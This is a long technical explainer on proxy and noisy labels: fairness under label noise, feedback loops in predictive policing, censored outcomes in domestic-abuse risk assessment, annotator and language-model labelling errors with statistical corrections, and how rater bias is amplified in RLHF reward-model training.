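| Non-offenders labelled high risk | 40 of 600 (7%) | 88 of 600 (15%) |

The model satisfies equalized odds on rearrest, but non-offenders in group 2 are more than twice as likely as those in group 1 to be labeled high-risk. The people without a rearrest in group 1 include more offenders who were not caught. The model often correctly labels these people high-risk, but they count as false positives when rearrest is the label, so group 1's measured false positive rate is higher than its true rate.

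*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives a formula in which the true gaps are proportional to the differences in error rates. For this example, it predicts a 12-point gap between the groups' true positive rates and no gap in false positive rates. Both predictions are wrong. The proof assumes that predictions are unrelated to the true outcome once the recorded label is known, which cannot hold for a model that predicts the true outcome well. The paper's corrected fairness constraints use the same formula, so developers should not rely on them either.

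In their experiment, they flipped 30% of women's labels in an income dataset and left men's labels alone. Requiring equal true positive rates then reduced accuracy more for men, whose labels were correct (from 80% to 73%), than for women (from 92% to 88%).

### When not to build the model

Before choosing a correction, a developer can try the Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues describe and which comes from earlier work on child welfare. The developer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still be wrong. A perfect rearrest model would predict exactly whom the police will arrest, including people arrested by mistake, and would miss every offender who escapes detection. If those predictions would not help a judge, a more accurate model of rearrest is not worth building.

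For an imperfect but relevant proxy, the developer can check whether uncertainty about detection changes the decision. If s could be anywhere from 30% to 60% and f is zero, a score of 9% means a true risk of between 15% and 30%. An agency that acts only on risks above 40% can leave this person alone, but one that acts on risks above 20% can't tell whether to act. If many people's ranges include the agency's threshold and nobody can collect a validation sample, the agency should not use the model for that decision.

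Crime prediction often fits this description. Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude that predicting crime from arrests is "always skewed by our prior assumptions about crime". Without a model, judges may rely on the same arrest records, so the case for not building one is strongest when the agency can help everyone without ranking them, or when a wrong score could put somebody in jail.

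## Checking whether use of the model changes its later labels

Once an agency acts on a model's scores, its actions can change the records it later uses to retrain the model. If police send more patrols to high-scoring places, they find more of the crime there, so the detection rate s rises in those places and falls in the places the patrols left. The retrained model can then predict more crime in the high-scoring places even if only detection has increased. The opposite distortion arises when an agency prevents an event that the model predicted, because no event is recorded and the correct warning is counted as an error.

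### Two areas with equal crime

In an invented example, two areas each have 100 crimes a month, and past records show 52 crimes in area 1 and 48 in area 2. Each month, the police send seven of their ten patrols to the area with more recorded crime to date and three to the other. Each patrol finds 5 of the 100 crimes in its area, and residents report none.

| | Patrols (area 1 / area 2) | New records | Total records | Area 1's share of the total |
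|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 52 / 48 | 52% |
| Month 1 | 7 / 3 | 35 / 15 | 87 / 63 | 58% |
| Month 2 | 7 / 3 | 35 / 15 | 122 / 78 | 61% |
| Month 3 | 7 / 3 | 35 / 15 | 157 / 93 | 63% |

The detection rate is now 35% in area 1 and 15% in area 2. A model trained only on the new records would estimate more than twice as much crime in area 1 as in area 2.

The result depends on the allocation rule. If police split patrols in proportion to total records, area 1 would get 5.2 patrols and 26 of the 50 new records, so its share would stay at 52%. The initial error would persist without growing. Reports from residents also weaken the feedback loop. If residents of each area reported 40 other crimes a month regardless of patrols, area 1's share under the original rule would reach 57% after three months instead of 63%.

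### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known study of this loop is a simulation. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a US vendor of crime-prediction software, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. For comparison, they used a national health survey and an artificial population that matched the city's demographics to estimate where drug users lived.

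Two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Using the algorithm every day in 2011 would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate.

The algorithm produced that disparity by reproducing a pattern already in the records, which does not require a loop. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm would have sent police, and used the increased counts in later predictions. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted places and other places then kept growing. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation does not establish how much extra crime real patrols would have recorded.

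PredPol responded that it uses neither arrests nor drug crimes. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data also included reports that did not lead to an arrest. She and Isaac chose drug crime because the health survey offered a comparison independent of the police. In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) also cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict.

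### When the loop runs away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, an urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured according to which of two areas the crime occurred in. Each day, an officer visits the area matching the colour of a randomly drawn ball. The ball goes back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

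If the areas have equal crime rates, each area's share of visits eventually settles at a value that depends on chance and the starting records. Ensign and colleagues show that this value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 52 and 48 balls, the first area's long-run share would be between about 42% and 62% in 95% of runs. With five balls each, the range would be 21% to 79%. Collecting more data this way would never show that the areas have equal crime rates.

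If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every visit. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, where a proportional split would send only 52% of visits to the second area. But the shift can be very slow. Under the urn's rules, the second area would need about 2,000 times its starting records before it received twice as many visits as the first. With 50 starting records in each area and one visit a day, that would take over a million days.

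The feedback loop is much faster if crime rates differ more and old records expire. One simulation used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day for two parts of Oakland, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days, the visits converged on the area with more crime, although its share of visits would have been 56.7% if they had been proportional to crime.

Adding crimes that residents report changes this model's results substantially. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives that area about 60% of visits in the long run, close to the correct share, assuming residents of both areas report crime at the same rate. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol's algorithm, which seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

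Their correction discards the crimes that officers find in each area in proportion to that area's share of patrols. In the earlier example, area 1 got 70% of patrols, so the police would discard 70% of its 35 new records and 30% of the 15 from area 2, leaving 10.5 from each. They would keep every crime that residents reported, because patrols did not produce those records. With the correction, PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the right ratio in 300 simulated year-long runs, though they remained noisy.

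The correction assumes that a patrol finds the same share of crime in either area, so it does not help if officers search people more aggressively in one of them. An agency may also have to change its allocation rule, because the police in the example would keep sending seven patrols to area 1 as long as it was even one record ahead.

### Crimes that victims report

Records of crimes reported by victims can be biased even if patrols don't influence them. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, showed this in a simulation based on a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá. Between 13% and 33% of victims had reported the crime to the police, depending on the district. The researchers simulated crimes to match the survey, trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported ones, and each day selected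 the 50 cells, each one square kilometre, with the highest predictions.

Usaquén had the highest share of residents who were victims of crime (18%) but the lowest reporting rate (13%). The model predicted only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots there, compared with 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime. A cell in another low-reporting district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, needed on average 2.7 times as much crime as a cell in Kennedy before the model selected it.

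Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the predicted number of hot spots close to the true number in most districts, but the model often placed them in the wrong cells. Correcting their locations would require a reporting rate for every cell, and even a survey of 10,000 people is far too small to estimate those rates.

The runaway result in the urn model therefore depends on crimes that officers discover, while the misallocation in Bogotá arises from victims' reports alone. Victims' reports can also become part of a loop if policing changes how willing people are to call the police. Isaac cites research by Levitt on 26 large US cities, in which 10% more officers per resident went with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household larceny. Policing can also reduce reporting. Another study he cites estimates that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee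 made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police beat Frank Jude.

### When a correct warning looks wrong

Suppose police classify 100 domestic abuse cases as high-risk, and 40 of the victims would suffer serious violence again without help. Protective services prevent the violence in half of those 40 cases. The records then show further violence in 20 of the 100 cases, so the warnings appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. If the services had prevented all of the violence, every correct warning would look wrong. A model retrained on these records would underestimate the danger in similar cases, and an agency that trusted it might withdraw the help that was protecting victims.

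The agency needs to know what would have happened without its help, but these labels, even if perfectly accurate, record only what did happen.

*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) calls this a censoring problem. It studies predictions by police officers in England and Wales, not by a model, but the same problem affects both. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) describes an earlier stage of the research, which used about 154,000 incidents in Greater Manchester from 2014 to 2019. An officer at the scene asks 28 standard questions and classifies the case as standard, medium or high risk. High-risk cases receive protective services. The outcome was a repeat call within 12 months for an incident involving serious violence or a sex offence.

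Without adjustment, the officers' predictions had an AUC of 0.515, barely better than guessing, and they missed 88.8% of the cases that led to such a call. To adjust for censoring, the researchers used a causal forest, which combines many decision trees to estimate how much an intervention changes the outcome for cases with particular features. They combined that estimate with the actual outcome and whether the victim received help to estimate what would have happened without help. This method assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of whom to help was effectively random, which Grogger calls a strong assumption.

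The adjustment raised the number of correct warnings and lowered the number of false ones, as expected. But officers still predicted poorly in the 2026 paper, in some cases worse than chance. The 2024 results suggest why the adjustment didn't help more. Protective services reduced serious repeat violence by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, which Grogger treats as no effect, so the services can't have turned many correct warnings into apparent errors.

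Criminal charges reduced recorded repeat violence by about 5 percentage points, or 40% of the usual rate. A model that ignored charges would therefore underestimate the danger from the kinds of suspects whom prosecutors usually charge. The outcome also depends on victims calling the police again. If a bad experience discourages them from calling, the intervention will appear to have prevented violence that still occurred.

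### Is there field evidence of runaway loops?

Most of the evidence for runaway loops comes from simulations. The Markup (2021) attributes the shortage of independent reviews to companies' failure to release their raw data. Field trials offer little sign of a loop. In a randomized trial in Los Angeles, an algorithm chose patrol locations on some days and human analysts on others, and the researchers found no significant racial difference in arrests between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. In a Pittsburgh trial that Akpinar and colleagues discuss, police made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, far too few to distort a model. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) explains that the Pittsburgh researchers chose offences whose reporting was less likely to depend on police presence.

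Serious violent crime also fell in the Pittsburgh hot spots, by 34% in temporary ones and 24% in chronic ones. If the patrols caused these drops, the main risk in retraining the model was that it could move patrols away from places where they were reducing crime, which is the opposite of a runaway loop.

The Los Angeles result is weaker evidence than it seems, because human analysts can also create a loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine long-term use. In their simulation of 300 days in Baltimore, patrols became more concentrated under both PredPol's algorithm and simpler hot-spot maps. PredPol was usually fairer on average, but its bias grew faster. In some versions of the simulation, the police drifted towards white neighbourhoods, so a loop does not always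 increase the policing of Black areas.

There is better field evidence that police activity changes records. Isaac cites research on New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after police changed their strategy. The extra shooting arrests among people on Chicago's list may be another example. But researchers didn't track a model through repeated retraining in either case, so there is still little evidence of a complete loop. A loop is most plausible for offences such as drug possession, which police mainly find by looking for them.

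People might not stop a feedback loop either, an experiment with police officers suggests. In a preliminary draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 182 Colombian police captains which of two fictional neighbourhoods had more crime. The captains could see the number of reports and the share of crimes that residents reported. They were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when it did not. When reporting rates favoured one area and also rose wherever the captains sent patrols, 37% of them fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of overprediction. Advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates did not help on average, because the captains who needed it tended to override it.

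### Checks after deployment

An agency should log the score behind each action, what staff did because of it, and how each later record came about. For a crime, the log should show whether a victim called or an officer found it on a patrol prompted by the model. The EU AI Act requires logging capabilities for high-risk systems (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*), but a log of scores alone would not show which labels the model influenced. With the fuller log, a developer can retrain the model without the records from those patrols and see whether the ranking of places changes.

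The agency should also keep some cases outside the model's influence, for example by choosing the destinations of one patrol in ten at random. Random visits avoid the loop in the urn model because past records do not affect where the officer goes. Large errors can be detected with fairly few visits. About 200 visits to each area are usually enough to tell whether officers find a crime on 10% or 20% of visits, but distinguishing 10% from 11% takes about 15,000. Withholding protection from abuse victims at random would be much harder to justify. If there are too few places for everyone, the agency could use a lottery among cases near the cut-off, though it would learn little about the most dangerous cases.

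The last check is to compare the agency's records with an outcome it does not generate, such as hospital injuries or a victim survey.

| Police records in targeted areas | Outside measure | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | No change | Police are detecting more crime |
| Rise | Rises | Crime has increased |
| Fall | Falls | Crime has fallen, perhaps because of the patrols |
| Fall | No change | Victims are reporting less, or police are recording less |

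The comparison should include similar areas that the model did not target, since crime may be rising or falling across the whole city.

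## Using labels assigned by annotators and classifiers

A label such as "toxic" or "misinformation" exists only because a person or a model assigned it to a text, whereas an arrest or a hospital bill at least records something that happened. Developers use such labels to train a second model, and researchers use them as data, for example to compare how often two groups of users post abuse. Both usually treat the labels as the truth, and the labels' errors carry over into the model or study.

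Knox, Lucas and Cho (2022), in *Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies*, found 48 articles in three political science journals from 2018 to 2020 that used machine learning or similar methods. Over two-thirds of them estimated a proxy for an unobservable quantity that a causal theory required. Language models have since made labelling much cheaper. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on using language models as annotators in social science. Of these, 85 recommended the practice in at least some conditions, but 48 of the 85 ignored validation.

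### Human labelling as measurement

Survey researchers expect a person to give slightly different answers if asked the same question twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* applies this thinking to annotators. In its model, the chance that annotator i labels item j correctly on occasion t depends on the sum

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label and βⱼ is its difficulty. ρᵢ covers the annotator's stable tendencies, such as expertise or strictness, and σᵢⱼₜ covers whatever changes between occasions, such as tiredness. For subjective tasks, the model adds δᵢⱼ, the annotator's own reading of the item. For example, two people who disagree about whether a sarcastic remark is offensive may both be applying their own standards correctly.

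Adding annotators and taking a majority vote reduces errors caused by individual quirks and tiredness, but not errors on items that mislead almost everyone. It also discards minority readings, which is right only if the item has one true label.

The researchers tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had labeled each pair by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

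The odds of an error, measured against the consensus label, were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for clear ones. The fitted model implies an error rate of about 6% for a clear item and 35% for an ambiguous one. Part of this result is circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. Text features such as sentence length and shared words explained almost nothing.

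When the researchers instead counted a label as wrong only if the annotator who assigned it later rejected it, error rates varied greatly between annotators and hardly at all between items. When annotators judged each other's labels, their strictness varied slightly more than the difficulty of the items, and some pairs consistently agreed more than others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* concludes that individual truths fit the task better than a single shared truth. Four annotators are too few to establish this, since one unusually strict person could account for much of the variation. The results more strongly support the claim that annotators' errors have a structure, which most corrections for label noise ignore.

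### How an accurate classifier overstates a rare behaviour

Suppose 2% of 10,000 posts are abusive, and a classifier flags 90% of the abusive posts (s = 0.90) and 5% of the others (f = 0.05).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not abusive | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 94.9% of the posts. But it flags 6.7% of them, more than three times the true rate, and 73% of its flags are false. The correction for known error rates recovers the truth:

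(0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

The corrected rate depends heavily on f. It is 3.1% if the researcher estimates f at 4%, and 0.8% if the estimate is 6%. An estimate of f from 500 harmless posts has a standard error of about one percentage point, so even a careful researcher could easily be off by that much.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with the problem. The company uses a language model to label a daily sample of content and estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured share. The team therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, and applies the correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. In the earlier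 example, f is three quarters of the measured share. Pinterest's experts find that most false positives are borderline content, so an inflated figure may still reflect what users experience.

Comparisons between groups are more easily distorted. Suppose two equally large groups of users both post abuse 2% of the time, but the false positive rate f is 5% for one group and 8% for the other, perhaps because the classifier misreads the second group's slang. The flagged shares are 6.7% and 9.6%, so the second group appears to post 44% more abuse. Correcting both figures with the average f of 6.5% makes the comparison worse, giving estimates of 0.2% and 3.8%. Using each group's own f recovers 2% for both.

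### Why accuracy does not protect a regression

The labels in that comparison are 95% accurate for one group and 92% for the other, yet they create a gap of 2.9 percentage points where none exists. A regression on the same labels would attribute the gap to group membership.

If s and f are the same for everyone, a difference between groups shrinks to s − f times its true size, or 85% here, but keeps its direction. Errors that vary with an explanatory variable can create an effect or reverse one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the formula for a linear regression on a group indicator Z, where ε is the error in the label:

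estimated slope = true slope + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

If the labels are too high by δ/2 in one half of the data and too low by δ/2 in the other, the errors average zero, but the slope is wrong by δ.

Knox and colleagues call a proxy "contaminated" if something besides the intended concept influences it. They discuss research on whether local television news became more partisan after a conservative company bought many stations. The researchers measured slant by comparing the language of the news with that of partisan speeches in Congress. If rural stations and rural politicians both talk about farm subsidies, rural news could be scored as partisan. An analyst can adjust for whether a station is rural. But if the new owner ordered more farm coverage without changing the station's politics, the purchase would still change the measured slant, and adjusting for rural location would not correct the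 error.

Knox and colleagues show that an analyst can use imperfect labels to infer the direction of an effect, though not its size, if the cause and the outcome are both yes/no variables, the cause doesn't contaminate the label, and the analyst has adjusted for other common causes. They also warn that ordinary standard errors are too small because they don't include the uncertainty in the model that produced the labels.

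*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels were 90% accurate, but the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Using real texts, Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 annotation tasks from published research with 18 language models, then used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and small models about half the time, mostly by missing real effects. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in this risk.

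The 31% figure probably exaggerates the practical damage. Baumann and colleagues treated the conclusions from human labels as correct, although those labels contain errors too, and a p-value that moved from 0.04 to 0.06 could count as a wrong conclusion. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the risk was lower for more accurate ones. Their result on deliberate misuse is harder to dismiss. By choosing among the models and a few prompts, a researcher could have made 94.4% of the absent effects look statistically significant.

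### Correcting a study with a random sample of expert labels

A researcher does not need to know s and f if experts label a random sample of the texts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine such a sample with a model's labels for everything else. To estimate a rate, the method calculates

(average model label for the texts experts did not read) + (average of expert label minus model label in the sample)

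Suppose experts read 500 of the 10,000 posts. On average they find 24.5 false flags and one missed case of abuse, so the second term is −23.5/500, or −4.7 percentage points. Adding this to 6.7% gives 2%. The method also works for medians and regression coefficients, and its confidence intervals are valid without assumptions about the model that produced the labels.

Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, instead calculates a corrected outcome for each text:

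Ỹ = ĝ + (R/π)(Y − ĝ)

Here Y is the expert's label, and ĝ is a prediction of it from the classifier's label and any other information. R is 1 if an expert read the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher selected the text for expert reading. In the example, π is 500/10,000 = 0.05, and ĝ is about 0.27 for a flagged post because 27% of flagged posts are abusive. A flagged post that no expert read has the value 0.27. If an expert read the post and found no abuse, its value is 0.27 + 20 × (0 − 0.27) = −5.1. If the expert confirmed the abuse, its value is 0.27 + 20 × (1 − 0.27) = 14.9. As with the corrected arrest labels, only the average of these values is meaningful. The researcher then runs the planned regression with Ỹ as the outcome.

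The method works because R/π averages 1 for every text, so on average ĝ cancels out and leaves Y. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it in large samples, even if the classifier's errors differ between groups. The researcher splits the texts into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other parts, so that ĝ is not fitted to the labels it predicts.

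The errors cancel only if π is known and above zero for every text. Researchers can have experts read a larger share of the flagged posts, as long as they record each post's probability of being selected. They cannot use a sample of posts that users happened to report, because nobody knows how likely each post was to be reported. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, since its correction works only if the errors in the sample represent the errors elsewhere.

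Neither method guarantees a precise answer. With 500 expert labels, the standard errors in the example would be:

| Method | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0.63 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, original version | 1.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 0.55 points |
| Design-based supervised learning | 0.55 points |

The original version does worse than ignoring the classifier, because so many false flags add noise to the correction. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the classifier's labels by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 0 removes the classifier's labels, a weight of 1 gives the original method, and the best weight here is about 0.25. Design-based supervised learning does equally well because ĝ already counts each flag as only 0.27. With either method, the classifier's labels for all those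 posts help only as much as about 140 extra expert labels would. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that researchers can improve efficiency by keeping a language model's probabilities instead of only its most likely answer.

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets. In one, a language model labelled misinformation with 77.6% accuracy, and confidence intervals based on its labels alone contained the true rate 0.6% of the time. Their method, which also used 100 expert labels, raised that coverage to 96.2%. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. For toxicity, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the method barely reduced the typical error, from 5.0 points to 4.9.

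Baumann and colleagues found that corrections of this kind brought false positives down to the intended rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. When there are few expert labels, a confidence interval that reflects the real uncertainty is wide, so more effects are missed. The main remedy is to collect more expert labels. The corrections also assume that the experts' labels are correct, and they do not identify which unread posts the classifier got wrong.

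### Toxicity labels and dialect

The slang example resembles a real problem with African American English, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research from 2019 in which Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect labelled it offensive less often, which suggests that some of the original labels reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect.

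In 2022 Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Hiring more annotators with similar beliefs would make the labels more consistent without making them more accurate.

Labels also depend on the question annotators are asked. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), people from different groups rated the same comments. The predicted probability of asking for a comment's removal was 39% for Asian participants, 35% for Black participants and 33% for Hispanic participants. Women wanted comments removed more often than men did, although they did not rate them as more toxic. "Is this toxic?" and "Should this be removed?" therefore produce different labels, and a platform has to decide which one measures its target.

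Measuring dialect bias may itself rely on a classifier to label the dialects. *How AI Fails* (2025) compares 10,000 tweets in African American English with 10,000 in Standard American English. A model assigned the dialect labels, and the researcher kept only tweets whose label had a probability above 80%. Such a comparison leaves out tweets with few signs of either dialect.

Recent moderation systems still make errors that depend on whom a text is about. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often treated group names such as "black" as signs of hate. They flagged harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people too often, and missed hate expressed in coded language.

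Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used hateful sentences without slurs or swearing and harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. The table shows results for three guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe text.

| Guard model | Harmless flagged, English | Hate missed, English | Harmless flagged, Arabic | Hate missed, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
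| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% | 43% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% | 69% | 16% |

The larger Qwen3Guard model made fewer errors of both types in English but missed more hate in Arabic. A researcher who used it to compare hate speech across languages would partly be measuring the model's accuracy in each one. These error rates do not apply to ordinary posts, because the test sentences are deliberately difficult and the models were built to check requests to chatbots. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety systems.

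### People who quote or answer abuse

Somebody who reports an insult often has to repeat it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) calls this mentioning words rather than using them. Systems that miss the difference censor counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful posts). Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services flagged too much counterspeech, and Sabadin and colleagues found that the smallest guard model they tested flagged about 65% of the counterspeech examples.

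A classifier's errors can have a large effect on a second model trained on its labels. Suppose each of 100 abusive posts gets one reply that quotes it in order to object, and a classifier flags 90% of the abusive posts and 65% of the replies. Then 42% of the flagged posts come from people objecting to abuse. A developer who used these flags to train a model to detect abusive users would train it to associate objecting to abuse with being abusive.

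Teaching a system to distinguish use from mention reduces these mistakes, but the 2024 paper acknowledges the risk that people may present hateful content as a quotation or use counterspeech to harass those they disagree with.

### Language models as annotators

Language models are attractive annotators because they are cheap and fast. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's labelling costs fell more than tenfold, while the decisions were similar in quality to those of human reviewers. But researchers often check a model's labels by running the model again or by comparing them with another model's labels, and both checks are less informative than they seem.

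Asking the same model to label the same text again detects only random error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a model that systematically assigns higher scores than people do. Such a model could give the same wrong score every time.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer systems, using 5,003 judgements of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. It compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a classifier-like model that outputs only probabilities. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language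 models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also made those errors.

Some of these "errors" may be in the human labels. On all seven sets of texts with graded ratings, the models agreed with each other more than with people. But on four of the six sets where Rao and Callison-Burch could make the comparison, the models agreed with the human labels better than individual raters agreed with the average of the other raters. The models also tended to give lower ratings than people, possibly because the raters followed conventions that the instructions did not mention. The evidence that the models share a fault is strongest for essays by language learners, where human raters agreed with each other far better than the models agreed with them.

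Agreement between labellers is weaker evidence that a label is correct when they share errors. Suppose three models each label yes/no questions with 90% accuracy. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 cases. If all three are instead wrong on the same difficult 5% of questions, and their other errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 17 cases. *JABER* (2026) proposes a quality check that estimates the probability that a label is correct together with the probability that the judges share a bias, and allows for both possibilities as new judgements arrive.

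Shared errors also matter for researchers who have no expert labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) develops a correction that uses at least three imperfect labels for each text. Such methods usually require the labels' errors to be unrelated once the true answer is known, which is unlikely if the labels come from three similar language models.

The problem is worse if the annotator resembles the model under test. Suppose both are 90% accurate on yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, the tested model will appear 82% accurate when scored against the annotator's labels, but if they make exactly the same errors, it will appear perfect. A model trained on the annotator's labels tends towards making the same errors. Developers can use a language model to label the training data and still have people label a random sample for the test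 without seeing the language model's answers.

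## Training reward models on imperfect preference labels

Developers of AI assistants often train them in three stages. First, raters read a prompt and two answers and choose the better one. The developers then use those choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train a language model to write answers that score well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

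The rater's choice is a proxy label for the target outcome, the quality of the answer. Raters may also favour an answer for its length, its tone or its agreement with their views, and the reward model learns these preferences along with their judgements of quality. Testing the model on more choices by the same raters does not reveal the problem.

### From a small bias to a large one

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

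P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Rearranging this gives the log-odds of the choice:

log[P / (1 − P)] = r_A − r_B

Training minimises the logarithmic loss on the raters' choices, so with enough data the difference in reward between two responses converges to the log-odds that raters choose one over the other. If raters prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, A's reward ends up 1.39 higher than B's, whatever their reasons.

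Suppose two equally good answers differ only in an irrelevant feature, such as a warmer tone. Raters who ignored tone would choose each answer half the time, and the rewards would be equal. If warmth raises the warmer answer's share of choices from 50% to 53%, the fitted reward difference is log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses this example to trace a bias through the later stages.

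The language model's training maximises

average reward − λ × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old ones. The penalty strength λ sets how much that movement costs. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward/λ)

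A reward advantage of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of the warmer answer by e^(0.12/λ). If the starting model gave the two answers equal probability, the result depends heavily on λ:

| Penalty strength λ | Odds multiplied by | Share of warmer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

When λ is 1, the language model reproduces the raters' slight preference for warmth. Lowering λ to 0.1 turns an even choice into a 77% to 23% split in favor of warmth, a stronger preference than any group of raters had.

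A weak penalty also amplifies real differences in quality, which is why developers want one. An answer preferred 80% of the time has a reward advantage of 1.39, which multiplies its odds by about a million when λ is 0.1. So when the language model must choose between a warm answer and a better one, it usually gives the better one. But it can often write an answer that is both good and warm. If warmth is unrelated to everything else that affects the reward, the share of warm answers rises from 50% to 77%.

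### Random and systematic errors by raters

A language model writes the answers that the reward model scores and is trained to write more answers like the high-scoring ones, whereas a court applies a risk score to whichever defendants come before it. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so training makes both kinds more common.

In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. This favors answers that the reward model overrates, even if its errors average zero. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the reward model overrates the winning answer by about 1.8. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's reward is on average about 2.5 above the mean, but only half of that advantage comes from higher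 quality.

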